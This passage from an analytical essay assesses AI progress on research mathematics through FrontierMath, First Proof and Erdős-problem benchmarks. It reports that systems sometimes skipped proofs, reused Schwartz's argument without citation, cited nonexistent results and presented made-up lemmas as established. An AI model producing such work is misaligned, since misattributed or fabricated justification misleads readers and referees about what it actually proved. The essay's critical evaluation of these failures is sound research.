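for every $k$. Since $N_k=5^k+1$ for $k=1$ to $5$, the sums of the first five powers are all zero. This forces the six numbers to be the roots of an equation $t^6+c=0$. Weil's theorem also gives their product, $5^3$, so $c=125$. Each $\alpha^6$ is then $-125$, each $\alpha^{18}$ is $(-125)^3=-5^9$, and

$$N_{18}=5^{18}+1+6\cdot 5^9=3{,}814{,}708{,}984{,}376.$$

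Nobody would guess this number. But someone who knows the theorem needs little else, because a computer can count the points over the small fields and the rest is textbook algebra. A model could solve the problem without having seen its answer, using a method about 80 years old.

### From under 2% to 97.6%

Downes.ca reports that none of the leading models Epoch AI first tested in 2024 reached 2%. Scores in the table from before the June 2026 revision are for the original problems.

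| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 (%) | Tier 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model tested | Under 2 | – |
| December 2024 | o3, OpenAI's figure | 25.2 | – |
| April 2025 | Public o3, Epoch AI's figure | About 10 | – |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29 | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 19 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50 | 38 |
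| After the revision | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0 |
| After the revision | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6 |

The first big jump in FrontierMath scores was partly an artifact. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's own result for the released model was about 10%, according to a post collected by Lightnews. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates that result to April 18, 2025.

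Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's figure may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, possibly an early set of 180 rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that, according to ARC Prize, every released setting of o3 used less computing power than the early version ARC Prize had tested.

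The choice of problems can't explain most of o3's drop from 25% to 10%. According to figures in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Tier 3 made up 25% of the early set and 40% of the later one. Even if o3 solved no Tier 3 problems and did equally well on the other tiers in both sets, the change in mix would have lowered its score only to 20%. The rest of the drop probably came from the model, the harness or the computing power, so the 25.2% was the score of a system the public could not use.

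Epoch AI also compared o4-mini with people. Eight teams, made up of about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, worked on 23 of the problems for four and a half hours with internet access. The average team solved 19%, o4-mini solved 22%, and the eight teams together solved 35%. At least one team also solved each problem that o4-mini solved. No team had experts in all the subjects, though, and people would probably have gained more from extra time than the model would.

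Scientific American reports that Elliot Glazer, who led the project at Epoch AI, turned to Tier 4 after o4-mini solved around 20% of the earlier questions. According to 量子位, the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives o4-mini a score of 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

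Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems then in the tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The model also solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because AI had solved every problem in it at least once.

Much of the rise in Tier 4 scores came from problems that no AI had solved before, not just from greater reliability. Together, models had solved three problems by July 2025, nine by October and 20 by early 2026.

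### Errors in 42% of the problems

Scores after June 2026 are on a corrected test. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the June 12 version, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It had estimated at launch that 7% were faulty.

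A faulty problem can make a capable model look weak. In one public problem, the printed question did not match the intended one. Several models correctly answered the printed question, giving 281,718,171,540, but got no credit.

The revision therefore makes the rise on Tier 4 look somewhat steeper than it was. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven, which leaves about 30 that were sound from the start. Even if all three solved by July 2025 were among those 30, models had solved only about 10% of the sound problems, still far below the later 97.6%.

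### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not mention this when it announced the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

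This was a serious problem for a benchmark whose value depends on secrecy. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer wrote of the benchmark's "collapse". In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and a reader told him to get that in writing. Even a company that keeps such a promise can benefit from access. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* observed that a company that can run the test whenever it likes can use the scores to guide the development of its models.

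Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. For Tier 4 it went further and withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
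|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce. By the leakage formula used for AIME, a model that had learned about 17% of the solutions OpenAI held would show this gap, but chance could easily produce it too. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5 Pro had shown the same tendency. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were in the withheld set.

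Other companies' models provide a further check because only OpenAI had this access. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 90.2%. These companies could still have obtained the questions through testing, but each would then have had to collect them, solve them and train on them. The critics were right about the secrecy of the arrangement, but OpenAI's access explains little of the rise in scores.

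### Right answers without proofs

A model can still reach the right answer to a secret problem without justifying every step. OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 complete records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems, and 14 mathematicians studied them for Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores analysing o3 mini math reasoning*. The model's answer was right in 13 of the 29. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". One mathematician described how the model guessed a correct general statement from examples and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

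Most of the correct answers, though, involved no shortcuts. On about two thirds of the problems, the mathematicians rated the model at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant theorems, even though some problem writers had disguised which techniques were needed.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath when OpenAI tested it with a Python tool, but apparently could not solve a single recent IMO problem. Its near-zero score on the 2025 USAMO is consistent with this. A high FrontierMath score in early 2025 thus showed that a model knew a lot of mathematics and could calculate with it, but not that it could write a proof.

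Repeated runs of GPT-5 offer some evidence that blind guessing rarely works. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran the model 32 times on Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. Epoch then picked ten problems that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. Including the first 32 runs, GPT-5 made 1,320 attempts at these problems, and none succeeded. If a guess had even a 1% chance of being right, about 13 should have succeeded. These ten may have been unusually hard to guess, since every model had already failed on them, but the result is what one would expect if the large answers prevent guessing as intended.

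The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki examined 11 attempts at a Tier 4 problem he had written. The answer is a large whole number, and his solution has seven steps that each need a separate idea. Only one attempt got the right answer, although Naskręcki found that the attempts together covered most of the steps. If a model completes each of seven steps with the same probability $p$, its chance of finishing is $p^7$, and a success rate of 1 in 11 corresponds to $p\approx 0.71$. Raising $p$ to 0.95 would lift the success rate to 70%, so a moderate gain on individual steps can raise a benchmark score sharply. An attempt with a wrong final answer may also be a nearly complete solution.

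Models also took shortcuts on Tier 4. According to 量子位, the three solutions known when the tier opened all relied on assumptions that were correct but that the models had not properly justified. The last problem to be solved, written by Jay Pantone of Marquette University, had resisted shortcuts. Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical ways to avoid the work, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. That is good evidence of real reasoning on one problem. It doesn't show how many of the model's other answers rested on sound arguments, but a model that only extended numerical patterns would be very unlikely to score 97.6% on problems designed to defeat that approach.

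### New problems, old methods

A model that solves a problem that has never been public can't be repeating a stored solution unless the problem leaked or its solution was already in print in some other form. The second may have happened, at least in part, when GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a certain Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis was that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

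Epoch AI allows web searches in some of its tests, because looking up papers is part of research. Searching helps. Among the systems Epoch AI had tried on Tiers 1–3 by October 2025, only ChatGPT Agent had a search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other system did. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result, which is harder than copying it but is still a form of retrieval.

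The reviewers of o3-mini described something close to the template claim. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and recognizes the relevant material but is "unable to extend or apply it in a novel way". Another saw it try a few favorite ideas and make no real progress after they ran out. A third suggested that an olympiad problem for eighth graders might be harder for AI than counting the points on a certain kind of curve over a large finite field, a task very close to the sample problem above.

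Epoch AI reached similar conclusions about other 2025 models. Its *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok 4 favored long calculations and leaned on background knowledge, and its *AI in math* mentions "limited creativity" in the summary of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. These older verdicts describe models that scored at most 13% on Tier 4. Later models solved problems for which knowledge and calculation had not been enough in 2025. A narrow set of templates can't plausibly explain that, since the tier's problems come from many fields and from their authors' own research, but a very large stock of methods, combined flexibly, could, and the recombination claim allows for this.

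FrontierMath can't settle the claim that AI cannot handle novelty, because its grading program checks only the answer, not the argument behind it. Solvers also have an advantage they wouldn't have in research, since they know that each problem has a definite answer and that someone has already found it, usually within weeks. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős, where nobody knew the answers in advance and a full proof was required.

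## Unpublished research problems marked by experts: First Proof

Contest setters choose problems that a well-prepared student can solve in a few hours with school mathematics. Researchers work on problems that nobody has selected this way. A research problem may need techniques that only a few specialists know, or a proof of a hundred pages, and it may turn out to be the wrong question. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman proved it by building on Thurston's new way of thinking about such shapes and Hamilton's theory of how they change.

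Eleven mathematicians who consider contests an artificial domain wrote First Proof to test AI on questions from mathematicians' own work. Each question came up naturally in somebody's research, and that person has proved the answer but not yet put the proof online or presented it in a talk.

First Proof removes several differences between contests and research. The problems come from specialist fields, nobody designed them for an exam, and the answer is a proof that other experts have to read. But somebody has already stated each problem precisely and found a short proof. The proofs were roughly five pages or less in the first batch, at most eight in the second and at most twelve in the third. A solver who knows that a short proof exists can drop any approach that would take fifty pages. Most of the first ten problems were lemmas, intermediate steps in longer works whose main results the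 organizers thought were beyond current AI. The test also leaves out choosing questions and building theories, which the organizers consider at least as important as proving things.

As with FrontierMath's secret problems, a correct solution is strong evidence against the stored-solution claim. However, a similar proof may already be published, and the template claim depends on how much the models' solutions draw on such proofs.

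### February: ten problems and no official marks

Before the first batch, the organizers tested about 20 candidate questions on public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each question once, without follow-ups, and kept only those for which the models had not found an existing answer. The best public systems struggled with many of the final ten, though the organizers expected that follow-up exchanges would have produced better answers.

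First Proof published its ten questions about a week before releasing the solutions. Language models collectively solved at least six of them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Nobody officially marked the attempts, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board and found some proofs nearly impossible to check. It could also be hard to tell how much of the work an AI had done alone.

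OpenAI's entry involved human help. OpenAI set up exchanges between the model it was testing and ChatGPT to verify and format the proofs, and for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, objects that such help was strictly against the rules, although the organizers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like".

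Telling a solver which idea is worth trying again can save it weeks, so the February count is poor evidence of what AI can do alone. It is better evidence against the claim that AI only retrieves stored solutions, because the people who helped did not have the authors' proofs either.

### June: four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves. They put each one on a fresh cloud machine, gave it the ten problems and allowed it 24 hours without human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The systems could fetch papers from the internet. *Nature* called the second batch the first test to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

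One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. Princeton's harness, Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labeled with an animal name to hide which system had written it, and the editors gave it one of four verdicts. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The editors considered a revision minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the correction.

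Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. ProofCouncil had six passes, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness had five each, and Momus had one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The table shows what the problem setters and referees said about related work and how long the problems took people, or would take them.

| Problem | Nearest published work | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
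| 1. Computability theory | Similar arguments by Turetsky and others | Several days | 3 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | The setter's proof of a closely related theorem | Possibly years without that proof | 3 |
| 3. Discrete probability | A special case, and an old conjecture | – | 1 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Related techniques for a different situation | Two weeks, part-time | 0 |
| 5. Random differential equations | Classical methods that fail here | 4–5 weeks | 1 |
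| 6. Lattice theory | Very little | 4–5 months | 2 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | None on the main object, which was new | 3–4 hours | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | A special case of one key step | – | 0 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | A recent trick and known tools | – | 3 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | The same kind of argument for groups | 2–3 weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own, so ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, therefore gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten. Technical problems also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model.

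These scores are lower than they would be on randomly chosen lemmas, because screening removed the problems on which retrieval works best. The setters tried each candidate problem on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. The organizers also dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

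The harnesses cost much more than ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117, and ProofCouncil's nine cost $3,186. The UCLA harness cost $4,799, about 41 times as much as ChatGPT, and passed on the same five problems.

### The Möbius band and an uncited paper

Problem 2 is the clearest case of AI adapting a published proof. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. In a 2025 paper, Richard Schwartz proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide if it does not pass through itself. This conjecture had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it off and on for about four.

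For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles, each of which may change shape in a prescribed way. The smallest possible ratio is still $\sqrt{3}$, but his theorem doesn't apply directly because the triangles don't keep their lengths. He wrote beforehand that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate the argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could translate it fairly quickly.

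Three systems translated Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two other works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited his paper, but only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half was the part that followed him closely. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

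This is roughly what the template claim predicts, although the systems had to do more than fill in new numbers. Schwartz's proof also covers only half of the problem. The other half requires a construction that comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt{3}$, and ProofCouncil's construction, which uses six triangles, surprised the referees.

Missing citations also make it harder to tell how original a solution is. A reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper might have credited the systems with the idea that took him four years. One referee was evidently Schwartz, since he complained that the UCLA solution cited other papers but not "mine". Referees had a similar suspicion about problem 1, where two solutions resembled work by Turetsky without mentioning him. Referees could easily mistake an argument borrowed from a more obscure paper for a new one.

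### Solutions unlike the known ones

Abouzaid and colleagues identify problems 3, 5 and 9 as cases where AI systems produced novel arguments that differed from the human solutions.

In problem 3, weights $w_1,\ldots,w_m$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Keep each weight independently with probability $p$. For which $p$ is it always true that

$$\Pr[\text{the kept weights add up to at least } p]\ \ge\ p\,?$$

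If $p$ is between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights give a counterexample. You would have to keep both, which happens with probability $p^2$, less than $p$. Three equal weights rule out every $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2. At $p=0.4$, for example, you need at least two of the three, which happens with probability 0.352.

The statement is true when $p=1/k$ for a whole number $k$. If each weight is given one of $k$ colors at random, the color totals add up to 1, so at least one color has a total of $1/k$ or more. All the colors are equally likely to reach that total, so any particular color, say red, does so with probability at least $1/k$. Keeping only the red weights is the same as keeping each weight with probability $1/k$, which proves the inequality.

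To go further, one can keep several colors at once. The setters, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, noticed a connection between the problem and the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. This almost 40-year-old conjecture concerns how many groups of a given size must have a nonnegative sum when the whole list of numbers does. It is only partly proved, but the part they used settles the problem for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$.

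ProofCouncil did not notice the connection. It proved the known case $1/k$ and also the case $p=2/k$ for $k\ge 6$, which appeared new to the referees. We would expect a system that was good only at retrieval to find the old conjecture but fail to prove a new case. Neither answer is complete, so "solved" here means that the referees accepted a correct partial answer. The setters suspect that settling every $p$ up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the whole conjecture.

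Problem 5 provides stronger evidence. It concerns a curve that changes over time as heat flow smooths it and random noise disturbs it. Wherever the curve's height is exactly zero, it also receives an infinitely concentrated push. The question is whether the curve can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Classical methods for ruling this out need a less irregular push. The three setters took four to five weeks, and the work needed both people with ideas about equilibria and people who could make the necessary estimates.

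ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one equilibrium. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a published tool by Khoa Lê, to show that the push is a small disturbance in a precise sense. This implied that, after any positive time, any event with probability zero in the equilibrium without the push also has probability zero with the push. The rest of the proof used classical theory. The setters also used a sewing lemma, but differently, and their intermediate result was somewhat weaker. All three referees judged ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

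This proof is compatible with the recombination claim, since its ingredients were already in print. It is hard to reconcile with the template claim, because the standard approaches fail and the system found one that the specialists hadn't taken. The base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did not manage this alone. Its attempt cost $11 and obscured the central difficulty with an incorrect citation, whereas ProofCouncil's cost $313.

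Problem 9 asks for a family of objects whose number always equals certain coefficients from algebra. Three systems passed, and their families all differed from each other and from the setters' own. The referees thought ProofCouncil's family was simpler than the human one but more contrived. Since many families can give the right count, an unfamiliar answer here is weaker evidence of originality than an unfamiliar proof of a fixed statement.

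### Distance from the literature

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results, and give problem 2 as an example. If this tendency is strong, the problems that no system solved should resemble published results less than the others do.

Problem 4 fits this pattern. Larry Guth, who set it, used known techniques in an unfamiliar topological situation, and no system made substantial progress. Problem 10 is an exception. Its setters describe their proof as an analogue of a published argument about groups, carried over to von Neumann algebras, which are much more intricate. That sounds a lot like problem 2, but no system passed. Problems 6 and 7 are exceptions in the other direction. Problem 6 had little literature, and its setters had spent months on it, yet two systems solved it, and ChatGPT's proof followed the same general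 strategy as the setters' proof. The main object in problem 7 was completely new, but all four systems found a counterexample, as the setters had done within hours.

With only ten problems, a few exceptions matter a lot, so it may be more useful to ask whether a system could take the hardest step from existing work, as it could on problem 2. On problem 8, ProofCouncil cited the literature for a crucial fact that the literature doesn't contain, although the referees think it is probably true and spent a long time considering how to prove it. On problem 10, ChatGPT cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. On problem 4, ChatGPT attributed to Guth a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, then trivially deduced the answer from it. The referees repeatedly noticed solutions that explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over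 the difficult ones.

Such errors can be hard to catch because the rest of the proof looks competent. But ProofCouncil clearly reported that it had not proved problem 4, and the UCLA harness flagged the gap in its argument for problem 5.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch was meant to discourage false proofs. Systems could lose points for an incorrect solution, so submitting nothing could be better. For example, if a correct proof earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and a blank scored 0, a system should submit only proofs it estimates are more likely right than wrong. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered.

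The other four systems were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a harness, a new version of ProofCouncil that mainly added newer models, and two newcomers, MerLean and Humanize. First Proof lists MerLean's models as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Humanize's as Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Each system again had 24 hours and no human help.

First Proof (2026) announced on October 14 that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Humanize cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Kimi K3 was presumably trained on much of the same mathematical literature as its competitors, so its failure suggests that training on the relevant papers isn't enough to solve these problems.

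GPT-6 Astra did far better on these problems than on the open conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, where it had to write its proofs in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem.

### Why the batches don't add up to one score

The rules changed too much between the three batches to treat their results as a rising trend or to combine them into a success rate on 30 problems.

| | February | June | October |
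|---|---|---|---|
| Length of human proofs | About 5 pages or less | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Unclear | None | None |
| How experts judged | Informal discussion | One of four verdicts | Numerical scores, with penalties |
| Best official result | None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly in October than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if one counts problem 6, for which it never submitted a solution. Chance could also produce a gain of two, since a score of seven out of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points by the formula used for AIME. The two gains aren't independent evidence, because ProofCouncil relies largely on OpenAI's models.

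Later attempts at the old problems are even less comparable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ansatz, a new harness from some of the people behind the UCLA one, passed on all ten June problems, one of them with a partial result. But a model judged those proofs, which the authors caution is different from validation by experts, and the human solutions had been public for months when the paper appeared. When referees marked the earlier UCLA harness in June, it passed on five problems.

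### Which June patterns lasted

Citations improved between June and October but remained a weakness. In June, the referees reported missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and in at least eight of ChatGPT's ten. In October, they judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. A system can fail to cite a relevant paper without having used it, so these figures don't measure how often the October systems borrowed an argument without credit.

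The supposed link between failure and distance from the literature is harder to check in the October results. Every problem was solved by at least one system, and First Proof's announcement does not say whether the problems that individual systems failed were further from published work. It also does not mention whether any system found a proof unlike the human one. The best evidence of original arguments in First Proof therefore still comes from the June results of a harness built mainly on a model that GPT-6 Astra has since surpassed.

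## Open problems chosen in advance, with failures counted

Somebody already knew a short proof for every problem in First Proof. During 2026, AI companies also announced solutions to previously unsolved problems, some of them famous. Tao objected that most of this evidence was gathered without scientific controls. The announcements cover successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of computing used, the human help given to the model, and how close the problem already was to published work.

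Unreported failures matter most for judging reliability. Suppose one company tries ten open problems and solves them all, while another tries 10,000 and also solves ten. Both can publish ten correct proofs, and either set would refute the stored-solution claim. But the first model almost always succeeds, while the second succeeds once in a thousand tries. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They also add to Tao's list of complaints that companies rarely run different models on the same problems, so outsiders can't tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

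Testers can answer nearly all of these objections by fixing a list of problems before any model tries them, giving every model the same tools and budget without human help, and reporting every result. To address contamination, they also need to list only open problems, which have no complete published solution to copy. The model may still have read partial results or a method that needs only a small change to work.

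### Marking an answer that nobody knows

Open problems have no known answers for a program to compare submissions with. One way to grade them automatically is to choose problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of 50 such problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program.

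Adamczewski and Bloom list several drawbacks of the format. Most open problems require a general proof, so they don't fit it. Some of the checking programs look only for strong numerical evidence. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could have missed correct solutions. The object a problem asks for may also not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason. If so, the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%, and nobody knows which failures to count against a model.

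Lean avoids this difficulty because a model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is a fair problem too. The drawback is that formalizing a proof takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI solution to one famous Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derive a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

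### A search through 353 Erdős statements

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large test of this kind, which Google DeepMind ran. Contributors to an open-source library had translated part of Bloom's catalog of Erdős problems into Lean, and the researchers ran their harness on all 353 statements the library then contained.

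The harness starts from a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof, usually by breaking the theorem into smaller statements, and Lean returns error messages that guide the next draft. The model can send a smaller statement to AlphaProof, the system that took part in the 2024 IMO test. Other models rank the drafts so the search can focus on promising ones. The search ends when no `sorry` is left, or after 3,000 rounds.

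The harness solved 9 of the 353 statements for a few hundred dollars each. One of them, Problem 125, had been open since 1996. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit.

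They don't, and the proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as $3^5=243$ and $4^4=256$. The largest number below 243 in the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 in the second is 85, so two such smaller numbers add up to at most 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. The proof uses close pairs like this one repeatedly to make the sums sparser, until their share of the numbers up to certain limits is as close to zero as you like.

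Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote to their paper that the nine statements counted as successes belong to seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolve four of these. The proofs settle two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, whose main question is still open. The result on Problem 741 depends on what "density" means, and the problem is still open under one natural reading. The 353 statements also include separate parts and variants of the same problems, so 9 out of 353 isn't a success rate per problem.

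The failures follow a pattern that First Proof's referees also saw. In a sample of unsolved problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the best drafts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the model had made up but presented as established results. Lean rejects such proofs, though a hurried human reader might accept them.

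A much simpler harness with only Gemini and Lean later solved the same nine statements, so the specialized parts weren't essential, though they lowered the cost of solving the harder ones.

The researchers also used Gemini to translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. The harness proved 44 that people then confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproved.

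### Bloom's 68 conjectures

Bloom himself had criticized using his website as a benchmark. Its problems vary enormously in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the site listed them, and simple changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

For FrontierMath Erdős, he went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked those he found most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention over several decades. Epoch AI reports that he roughly estimated AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber until then.

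The choice of the 68 conjectures is personal, as Bloom says, and they aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which all the sums of two members are different, so one new idea might settle several of them. Another three give the only possible answers, 5, 6 and 7, to a single problem about coloring the plane, so proving any one would disprove the other two.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs and delegate work to copies of itself, and it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt succeeds only if the proof passes the Comparator check. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

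GPT-6 Astra came close to a third. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the harness calculated its costs at a cheaper model's rates and let it spend almost twice as much as intended. It disproved Problem 1 in this run, but at its real prices the attempt cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

They then tried GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and varying setups, bringing its total to five. This table covers all of its successes, including those in the benchmark run. The last column gives their first impression of how many distinct arguments the successes contain.

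| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost per success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They included 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, and all 172 failed.

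GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, and each of the other four models failed on both. The repeated runs make it unlikely that this difference was luck, as it easily could have been with a single run.

The outcome also depends far more on the problem than on luck in a particular attempt. About 7% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, six successes in six tries at one problem would practically never happen. Still, a few failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, and most of the 56 unsolved conjectures had only two to five attempts.

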